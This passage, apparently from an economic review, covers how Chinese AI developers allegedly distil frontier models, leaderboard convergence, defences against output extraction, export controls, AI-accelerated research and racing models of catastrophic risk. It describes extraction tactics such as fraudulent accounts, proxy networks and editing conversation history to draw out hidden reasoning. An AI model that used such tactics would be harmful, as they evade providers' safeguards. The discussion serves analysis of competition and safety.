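The evidence from K3 is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weak results on exploits, which take many steps to build. But K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 in a test of long office projects that produce spreadsheets, memos and presentations. Either Moonshot did a lot of reinforcement learning itself or copying works better on long tasks than the formula implies. The formula also gives every departure equal weight, though many would be harmless.

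### Crowded rankings, different strengths

Followers seem to have gained more ground on public leaderboards than the measured lags suggest. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gaps to the twentieth and fiftieth by 61 and 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also rose by a factor of 2.4, so the narrowing isn't only due to the leaders releasing more models.

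Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's gap in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, with its improvement at the next release. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, after adjusting for lasting differences between developers and for category-wide changes. If a developer released a model every six months and closed 48 percent of its gap to a stationary leader each time, the gap would shrink by about 10 percent a month. This is close to diffusion in Gan's model, but it includes the developer's own research as well as copying.

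Overall scores can converge while models remain good at different things. Suppose one developer scores 1,500 in coding and 1,440 in writing, and another scores the reverse. Their averages are equal, but on this kind of scale voters would prefer the first developer's answers in about 59 percent of coding comparisons. According to the leaderboard study, scores converge because effort brings smaller gains as a model improves, so a developer that is behind gains more from the same work. But if one developer gains more per dollar spent on coding and the other gains more per dollar spent on writing, each keeps its speciality.

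The data fit this fairly well. Google and Meta are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic belong to a different cluster. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, and most of the others fluctuated around it. Specialities have become less pronounced recently. The study doesn't establish that competition on the leaderboard caused any of this.

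Votes may also understate the gap between the top models. Once several models answer ordinary questions well, voters have little reason to prefer one, even if it is much better at tasks that take hours. The shrinking gap on LM Arena is therefore compatible with a steady lag of several months on harder tests.

In the step-by-step model, level firms earn higher profits when their products have different strengths, because the products are less interchangeable. A leader that expects to keep customers who prefer its AI model has less to lose when a rival draws level overall.

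### What a lead earns

A technical lead is valuable mainly because buyers move quickly to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. The typical leading version loses half its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its launch period and 96 percent within a year.

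When a version of a model loses share, newer versions from rivals take about four-fifths of the loss. The developer's own later versions take between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely its models substitute for each other. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. Raising a version's ability by one standard deviation, measured across the models on sale, multiplies its share by about fifteen. The rate at which a version loses share is roughly this sensitivity to ability times the speed at which rivals improve.

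How fast a leading version loses share depends on what people use it for. It loses half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but its share does not decline in translation. Programmers benefit from each improvement in ability, while someone translating a letter may already have a model that is good enough. A lead in programming is therefore worth more to gain, but it disappears sooner.

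Revenue falls much less than share because the market is growing fast. Over a typical leading version's first year, total revenue on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold, and versions still on sale after a year bring in about 8 percent less than at the start. Under another definition of a leading version, the drop is 39 percent. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, while large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly.

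The ability a developer accumulates and carries over to its next models loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, but it still lasts far longer than any single version. Preventing rivals from copying a model that is already six months old preserves little revenue for a leader, but keeping a training method secret may help with several later models.

### Can leaders lower the imitation rate?

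Under the earlier spending rule, a leader adds protection until the next unit would cost more than the loss it prevents. For AI, that loss is easier to estimate than the effect of protection. Nobody has published a measurement of how much any defence lowers h, and the costs to leaders show up mostly in what customers have to give up.

**Screening accounts.** In February 2026, Anthropic alleged extraction that averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A programmer using Claude every day could easily reach that number, so a leader has to look for connections between accounts to detect extraction. Stricter screening costs money and may block honest heavy users.

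The exchanges attributed to Moonshot concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas where K3 later had its strongest reported results. This fits Anthropic's account but doesn't prove that the answers were used to train K3. The allegations remain contested, and no court has ruled on them. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee said that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. The committee also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Leaders can't prevent this by screening their own customers.

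**Hiding the reasoning.** A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps are the most useful part of its output for a follower to train on. Leaders now often show only a summary of them or nothing at all. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic went further in October 2026 by stopping users from altering a conversation's history in ways that could draw out the reasoning, and by separating its older models more strictly from its newer ones. A leader gives up little by hiding the steps if customers only want the answer, but some customers want to check how the model reached it. Limits on editing conversations also affect people who had honest reasons to edit them.

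The most direct evidence that leaders can slow followers concerns Z.ai. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that the company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but then aimed for the end of the year. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If such safeguards lengthened a six-month lag to seven months, the catch-up rate would fall modestly, from 17 to 14 percent a month. The evidence for this effect is one person's explanation of a single late release, and AI developers often miss deadlines for other reasons.

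Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times that size. If so, this fits the step-by-step model's prediction that followers do more of their own research when they can copy less. But Z.ai might have developed the design anyway.

**Sharing what leaders detect.** When one leader blocks copying, a follower can turn to another leader's models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The follower then loses only the difference between the best model and the best one it can still query. That difference has been shrinking on the leaderboard, at least in the qualities voters notice.

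Leaders could tell each other which accounts and networks they have caught, and the House committees recommend sharing threat information. This would cost less than having each company find the same networks separately. But the company that detects the most would also be helping its competitors, the same problem as in the earlier example of two leaders and one follower. No one has published figures on whether sharing reduces copying.

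**Restricting or delaying release.** Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could be misused. Zhipu's model still matched its ability to build exploits within five months, although the gap might have closed even faster if Anthropic had released it. Even without access to Mythos Preview, followers had strong models to learn from. By July, CAISI was comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were both on public sale and scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits.

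A leader that delays releasing a model to protect its lead can lose a lot of sales. If an unreleased model loses ground to rivals as fast as a released one, a twelve-week delay halves the share it can win once it goes on sale, and the leader also misses sales during the delay. The leader might limit the loss by selling to selected customers or by using the model for its own research, and the research use would give it a separate reason to delay release.

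**Government action.** A government can slow followers at little cost to the leaders. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the United States had not added any Chinese developer to its export blacklist for distillation, although Zhipu was already on the list. On November 19, a Commerce Department rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A supplier of chips to such a data centre needs a licence above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Chip makers and the owners of those data centres bear most of the cost.

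This rule differs from a barrier to copying because a shortage of chips also makes it harder for a follower to replace lost copying with its own research. The shortage slows distillation too, since a follower still has to train on whatever it copies. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That would be a much larger effect than the one the sources describe for safeguards, but the forecast covers an extreme case and comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

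The rule came into force weeks after Anthropic's new safeguards, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which measure was responsible. A better test would compare abilities that followers learn mainly from leading models' outputs with abilities that depend mainly on large training runs. If the safeguards are responsible, the lag should grow first in the abilities learned from outputs.

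### Assets that copying does not transfer

A leader may be able to keep its profits even if rivals learn its secrets. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj write that a firm can be protected by control over knowledge, through secrecy or patents, or by control over complementary assets. These assets are what a firm needs besides the technology to make money from it, such as computing infrastructure, data and access to customers. They argue that tight control of these assets is likely to leave the AI market in the hands of a few large companies.

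Moonshot's experience after releasing K3 supports part of this. K3 was close to the leading models, but Moonshot didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand and had to pause new subscriptions for a time. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier that can guarantee how it handles their data and that they can hold liable if something goes wrong, which they don't get by downloading a model's parameters.

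Investors seem to have reasoned similarly. In the days around K3's release, Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's fell 17 percent, while Alphabet's fell 6.5 percent and Tencent's about 1 percent. The two companies that lost most sell models without a large established business around them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats this pattern as only suggestive, because chip shares were falling and companies were reporting earnings at the same time.

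Evidence on customers is less favorable to the leaders. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23 percent of the traffic. Their traffic had still grown nearly fortyfold since January 2025, and cheap tokens make up a smaller share of revenue than of volume. But many customers who were paying for something besides ability have proved willing to switch when the price difference is large enough.

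Complementary assets, such as loyal customers and better infrastructure, also affect how much a leader should spend on preventing copying. Suppose a leader's business is worth $100 million while it stays ahead and $40 million if a rival catches up, a loss of $60 million. If complementary assets raised the $40 million to $80 million without changing the value of staying ahead, the leader would lose only $20 million, and a given reduction in the chance of being caught would be worth a third as much. By this reasoning, large technology companies with many other products have the least to gain from strict defences, and specialised developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have the most.

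## Does AI that speeds up AI research make a lead last?

AI that speeds up AI research can make a lead last if having the best model speeds up a developer's research by more than copying helps its rivals. In most of the economic models above, a given research effort has the same chance of success however good a firm's technology already is. But if a better AI model makes the next one easier to develop, the leader also becomes better at research, and its lead can grow by itself. The leader's knowledge also spreads to rivals, which helps them catch up. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger today, because the most detailed outside evidence of faster research covers only one developer.

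### A lag in months and a gap in capability

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a wider gap in capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by a model's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months and a follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

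Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled about every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At that pace, the leader's time horizon is about 3.2 times that of a follower six months behind. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would be about 1.8 times as long. To keep the ratio at 1.8 after the speed-up, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three months.

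The factor of 3.2 is fairly reliable as a ratio of horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. A 10 percent change would put the factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

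Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons on tests may also overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

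### How much faster is a leader's research?

A METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If so, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

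Suppose a follower starts six months behind and keeps to the old pace, while the leader speeds up for a year. The next table shows the gap at the end of that year, measured in two ways.

| Leader's pace (old pace = 1) | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level | Time since the leader was at the follower's current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.4 | 10.8 months | 7.7 months |
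| 2 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2.9 | 28.8 months | 9.9 months |

Published lags correspond to the right-hand column. If the leader's pace doubles, the published lag rises by only half, while the work the follower still has to do triples. If both developers double their pace, the lag falls to three months even though the capability gap is unchanged. When the whole field is speeding up, a shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that followers are catching up.

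AI that speeds up both firms' research can still help the leader if it doesn't speed up copying. In the earlier example of a follower that must close five steps one at a time, the lead lasts 125 months on average when the leader's research rate is 4 percent a month and the follower's catch-up rate is 8 percent. Suppose copying provides 5 of those 8 percentage points. If AI doubles all three rates, the lead lasts half as long on average. If AI doubles both firms' research rates but not the rate of copying, the lead lasts 167 months on average, because the follower was gaining ground only with the help of copying. If only the leader's research rate doubles, the average length of the lead is infinite.

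METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only Anthropic, so it can't show which of these cases applies. Rivals may be getting similar help from their own models, or from Anthropic's. The published version also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge of how to use AI in research can spill over to rivals, and is trying to prevent this.

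### A model of gaps that reinforce themselves

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models a contest between two groups of countries and asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes permanent. He assumes AI that can do any work people can do. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains feed further gains, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance within a useful time.

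The term adapts an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Sytsma's version concerns income, not military or political power. It also doesn't require a sudden breakthrough, since a modest lead can grow through ordinary investment.

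The model follows three gaps between leader and follower. T is the gap in the quality of technology, D is the gap in how widely each side uses AI, and C is the gap in computing hardware. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a value of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means four times as much. With different letters from Sytsma's, the yearly changes are:

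T′ = aT + p × min(D, C) + f₁

D′ = bD + qT − s × max(D − C, 0) + f₂

C′ = gC + mY + f₃

The terms f₁, f₂ and f₃ represent a head start that lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps depend only on each other.

In the first equation, a is negative if diffusion closes the technology gap, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower. The number p measures learning by doing, which is how much the data and experience from wider use improve AI. In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use at rate q, and b is always negative because the gap in use closes as the follower adopts AI too. The term with s limits the leader's use of AI when it wants to use more than its hardware allows. In the third equation, the leader invests part of its extra income in hardware at rate m. The income gap Y equals T + D when hardware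 is plentiful and investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits the use of AI and how quickly ordinary capital, such as factories and equipment, adjusts.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits use |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Gaps grow if technology and use reinforce each other strongly enough | Gaps grow if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
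| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly | Gaps grow if technology, hardware and capital together reinforce each other strongly enough |

If hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the growth of the income gap. A hardware shortage can prevent that growth, unless the leader's income ends the shortage.

### An illustration with two gaps

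The case with plenty of hardware needs only the gaps in technology and use. Once the head start has faded, both shrink if

a + b < 0 and ab > pq

To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a is −0.5, b is −0.2, and p and q are both 0.3, then ab is 0.10 and pq is 0.09, so the gaps shrink. If the leader then weakens diffusion, for example by guarding its methods better, and a becomes −0.3, ab falls to 0.06, which is less than pq, so the gaps grow.

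The feedback through use explains the result. Left to itself, the gap in use would settle at 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 times the gap in technology. Learning by doing would then widen the technology gap by 0.3 × 1.5, or 45 percent of its size each year. Diffusion must close more than 45 percent of the gap a year to overcome this, so a rate of 50 percent is just enough but 30 percent is not.

Suppose the leader's technology is 65 percent better at the start (a gap of 0.5) and both sides use AI equally widely. The next table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's.

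| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong diffusion (a = −0.5) | 1.65 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Weaker diffusion (a = −0.3) | 1.65 | 2.19 | 3.84 |

The gaps change slowly in both cases. With strong diffusion, they eventually shrink by only about 1.5 percent a year, so halving them takes 47 years. A lead can last for decades even when the follower is certain to catch up. With weaker diffusion, the gaps grow by about 5 percent a year, and the leader is still far from total dominance after 20 years.

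Faster research could have the same effect as weaker diffusion. If diffusion still closed 50 percent of the technology gap each year but better AI widened it by 20 percent, a would again be −0.3. A leader might therefore cross the tipping point without doing anything new to stop copying. A small reduction in copying also helps a leader more when its research is speeding up, because there is then a smaller difference between how fast diffusion closes the gap and how fast research widens it.

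Scarce hardware makes growth harder to start in this example. Wider use then depends on how much hardware the leader has, and gaps shrink if a(g + m) > pm. If a is −0.3, p is 0.3 and g is −0.2, meaning the hardware gap closes by 20 percent a year without new investment, the gaps grow only if m is above 0.1. Sytsma compares 0.1 to wartime mobilisation, with about 10 percent of national income spent on AI infrastructure each year. His lower limit of 0.003 corresponds to global spending on cloud computing in 2025.

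Stronger learning by doing would change that. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a and g are −0.2, m is 0.1 and p is 0.9. The two sides of the condition are then 0.02 and 0.09, so the gaps grow despite diffusion and scarce hardware.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. He divided the simulations equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment. He recorded whether the gaps grew and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that level.

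| Length of head start | Capital adjustment | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gaps grow, but it makes a 100-fold gap more likely within 20 years. In the runs where the gaps grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income ended on average only about 30 percent above the follower's. Growing gaps are therefore a poor guide to how dominant a leader will be in the next two decades.

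The shares in the table depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for the technology term a, so they aren't probabilities for the real world. Sytsma draws a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs have a positive value. A positive a almost guarantees growing gaps in this model. The range also explains why 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps occurred in runs where the technology gap reinforced itself. The strong diffusion in the example above, at −0.5, lies outside the range.

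The upper limit of 0.5 comes from work by Eth and Davidson (2025) on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that this could plausibly happen even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. Sytsma takes their estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, a rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion:

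0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The same formula gives about 0.18 if we use METR's estimate of a doubled pace instead of the fourfold one. But the formula can't give a negative number, because it assumes that part of the speed-up survives diffusion. It also calculates how much the gap widens in a year, whereas a is that widening divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. METR's result therefore doesn't show that a is already positive.

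Eighty-two runs reached a 100-fold gap even though diffusion was closing the technology gap. In 80 of them, the leader kept investing extra income in hardware, wider use and better technology. Only two reached it through the feedback between use and technology alone, mostly because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of hardware. These runs were also slower. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, although some runs took only three years.

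### When can a follower still stop the leader?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower and its allies restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and expansion. In "ecosystem containment", they keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how many of the runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap avoided it by year 20.

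| Policy | When technology reinforces itself | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on investment and wide use, because it weakens several links in that chain at once. It works poorly against self-reinforcing technology, partly because Sytsma assumed it would have only a small effect on a. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24, so the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that cut a leader off from most of its computing power might do much more.

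Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this best when technology reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it starts early, twice as many as if it starts at a fivefold income gap. When technology doesn't reinforce itself, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, so strength matters more.

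The two-gap illustration shows another disadvantage of waiting. Suppose diffusion is weak for ten years and a policy then restores it to its earlier strength. The gaps start to shrink again, but after 20 years the leader's income is still 1.92 times the follower's, compared with 1.31 times if diffusion had been strong throughout. This is because the gap is larger by year ten, even though the policy works as well then as it would have in year one.

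These results aren't a direct test of current American export controls, which a leader is using against followers. The closest equivalent in the model would be a leader that reduces the follower's hardware or weakens diffusion. Sytsma didn't simulate that, but the two-gap illustration suggests it could make shrinking gaps grow.

### What the RAND model leaves out

In Sytsma's model, each side invests, learns and copies at rates that stay fixed throughout a run, however the contest goes, unless a policy that Sytsma imposes changes them. Neither side chooses its strategy. A follower can't give up when the gap becomes discouraging, take a risky shortcut or do more research when copying gets harder. A leader can't reduce its effort once it is safely ahead or decide how much to spend on secrecy.

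These choices could change the result in either direction. In the earlier example of a leader that pays for protection, the follower's own research replaced roughly a quarter to a third of the lost copying. In the two-gap illustration, it would have to replace three-quarters of the lost diffusion to bring a back to the tipping point of −0.45. A response of the earlier size would therefore slow the growth of the gaps but not stop it. If the follower became discouraged instead, the gaps would grow faster.

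Sytsma also assumes that diffusion closes the same share of a gap whatever its size. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. Bostrom considered the opposite possibility. He argued that imitation usually works against a leader, but that a follower can fall so far behind that it no longer understands enough to use the leader's advances. A lead that would shrink while small could then grow once it passed a certain size.

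The model also assumes that hardware improves technology only by allowing wider use of AI. In practice, AI developers use chips to run experiments and train models too, so a leader with more hardware gains an advantage in research even if its customers use no more AI than before. Including this advantage would make gaps more likely to grow. The model leaves out allies, trade between the two sides and lucky discoveries as well, and some of these would help the follower.

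### Can a follower use the leader's own model?

When AI speeds up AI research, a leader's most important choice is perhaps whether to release its best model. Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improving AI would secure a lead (*All of Parker_Whitfill's Comments + Replies*, Effective Altruism Forum). Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to develop GPT-7, and GPT-7 to develop GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to develop GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

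The follower can use GPT-8 as a programmer and research assistant, which, unlike distillation, doesn't require training on GPT-8's answers. Such requests look much like those of any other software company. If both developers got equal help from GPT-8, the leader would lose the part of its advantage that comes from having a better research tool. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap would stop reinforcing itself, though the leader could still gain from wider use and more hardware.

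However, Whitfill's follower doesn't necessarily move ahead. OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else and may be well into developing GPT-9 by the time it releases GPT-8. The follower also needs enough chips to run many copies of its new assistant and test their ideas. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it might have the same quality of help but only a tenth as much.

Several forum users replied that leaders could keep their best models to themselves. One, JoshYou, suggested that a leader could also limit how much outsiders use its models. Another, calebp, expected leaders to sell weaker general models, models that are strong only in narrow areas, or finished products made with AI. A follower would then always work with an older or narrower tool. MichaelDickens pointed out that this protection would fail if somebody stole the model.

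Leaders already have stronger models than the ones they sell, as the earlier evidence on withheld models showed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. At least some of the speed-up therefore happens while outsiders can't use Anthropic's best research tool.

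When AI progresses faster, a given delay in releasing a model leaves followers further behind. When time horizons double every seven months, a follower whose best available tool is three months old works with a horizon about 26 percent shorter than the leader's. When they double every 3.6 months, the same delay makes it about 44 percent shorter. But faster progress also means that a developer loses more sales by delaying, so one that relies on sales to pay for its chips can't keep its best model private for long unless the model improves its research enough to make up for the lost income.

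## What changes if the race itself is dangerous?

In the models discussed so far, faster innovation is mostly good, and rivals can hurt each other only financially. Other models add a risk that progress will cause a disaster that ruins every developer. Slowing imitation then affects safety as well as profits. A developer with a long lead has time to be careful, but the secrecy that protects its lead may stop rivals from seeing whether it is being careful.

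### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus its safety level is highest wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

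If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower), where Δ is its capability gap over the team in second place. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win would also give it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 80 percent.

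Knowing more about capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. The next table applies the model's formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range.

| What each team knows | Risk with enmity 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2 | Risk with enmity 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
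| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy has a drawback the model leaves out: it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

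Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that publishing code and research would narrow developers' leads near the end of the race. Suppose a method of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead might be overtaken by a less careful rival while doing it. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable. But openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. Bostrom argues for these conclusions without a formal model of copying.

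### When do two rivals stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask why rivals with that preference might still keep going. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed, and each chooses only when to stop permanently. While either firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

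A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit from further progress exceeds the hazard rate. In one example, with time measured in years, progress raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year. If its rival is level with it and makes no progress, the firm also takes customers from the rival, which at first adds another 50 percent a year. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, compounded continuously.

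| Who decides when to stop | Stopping time | Hazard rate at that time | Risk of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that can bind themselves to stop together | 1.0 years | 30% a year | 22% |
| A firm whose rival never left the starting point | 1.9 years | 43% a year | 44% |
| A firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to stop now | 3.5 years | 80% a year | 78% |

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 years in every equilibrium. Both firms would prefer to stop together after one year, because neither gains customers from the other when both advance. But if they planned this, either could profit by continuing a little longer. At 3.5 years, even a firm left racing alone would want to stop. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will stop too, so neither goes further. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg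 and Koh calculate for this kind of case, both firms stop at 3.5 years.

The lower limit comes earlier because a firm with a distant rival already has most of the customers and gains less from further progress. This suggests that keeping a follower far behind could make a leader stop sooner. This is an inference because the firms in this model start level and cannot copy each other.

### Slow news and distrust

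Stopping first is riskier if the rival takes time to notice, because the firm that stopped loses customers in the meantime while the danger continues. The 1983 patent race model also had a delay, but it was in seeing a rival's progress, and it could keep a follower in the race.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example of slow news has a constant hazard rate of 100 percent a year, an interest rate of 10 percent, and profits that rise by 50 percent a year with a firm's own progress and fall by 25 percent with its rival's. Both firms would gain by stopping immediately. But racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach its rival. If news travels faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although each would prefer the other to stop first. In this example, a delay of a few months is therefore too short to cause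 an endless race between firms that trust each other to be rational.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops racing, and that news takes two years on average to arrive. If each firm believes the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race forever. At 50 percent, two firms that are in fact rational have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

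These thresholds are low because the danger is great. By the same formulas, if the hazard rate were 60 percent a year, the firms would always race unless each thought there was at least a 38 percent chance that the other was rational.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also make stopping harder before it makes it easier. When each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can agree on a date to stop if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, neither stops, because each would rather wait to see whether the other has. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon respond. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that depends on both firms stopping at once.

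All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if systems already built remain dangerous, a higher but constant level of risk prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

### Unreleased models

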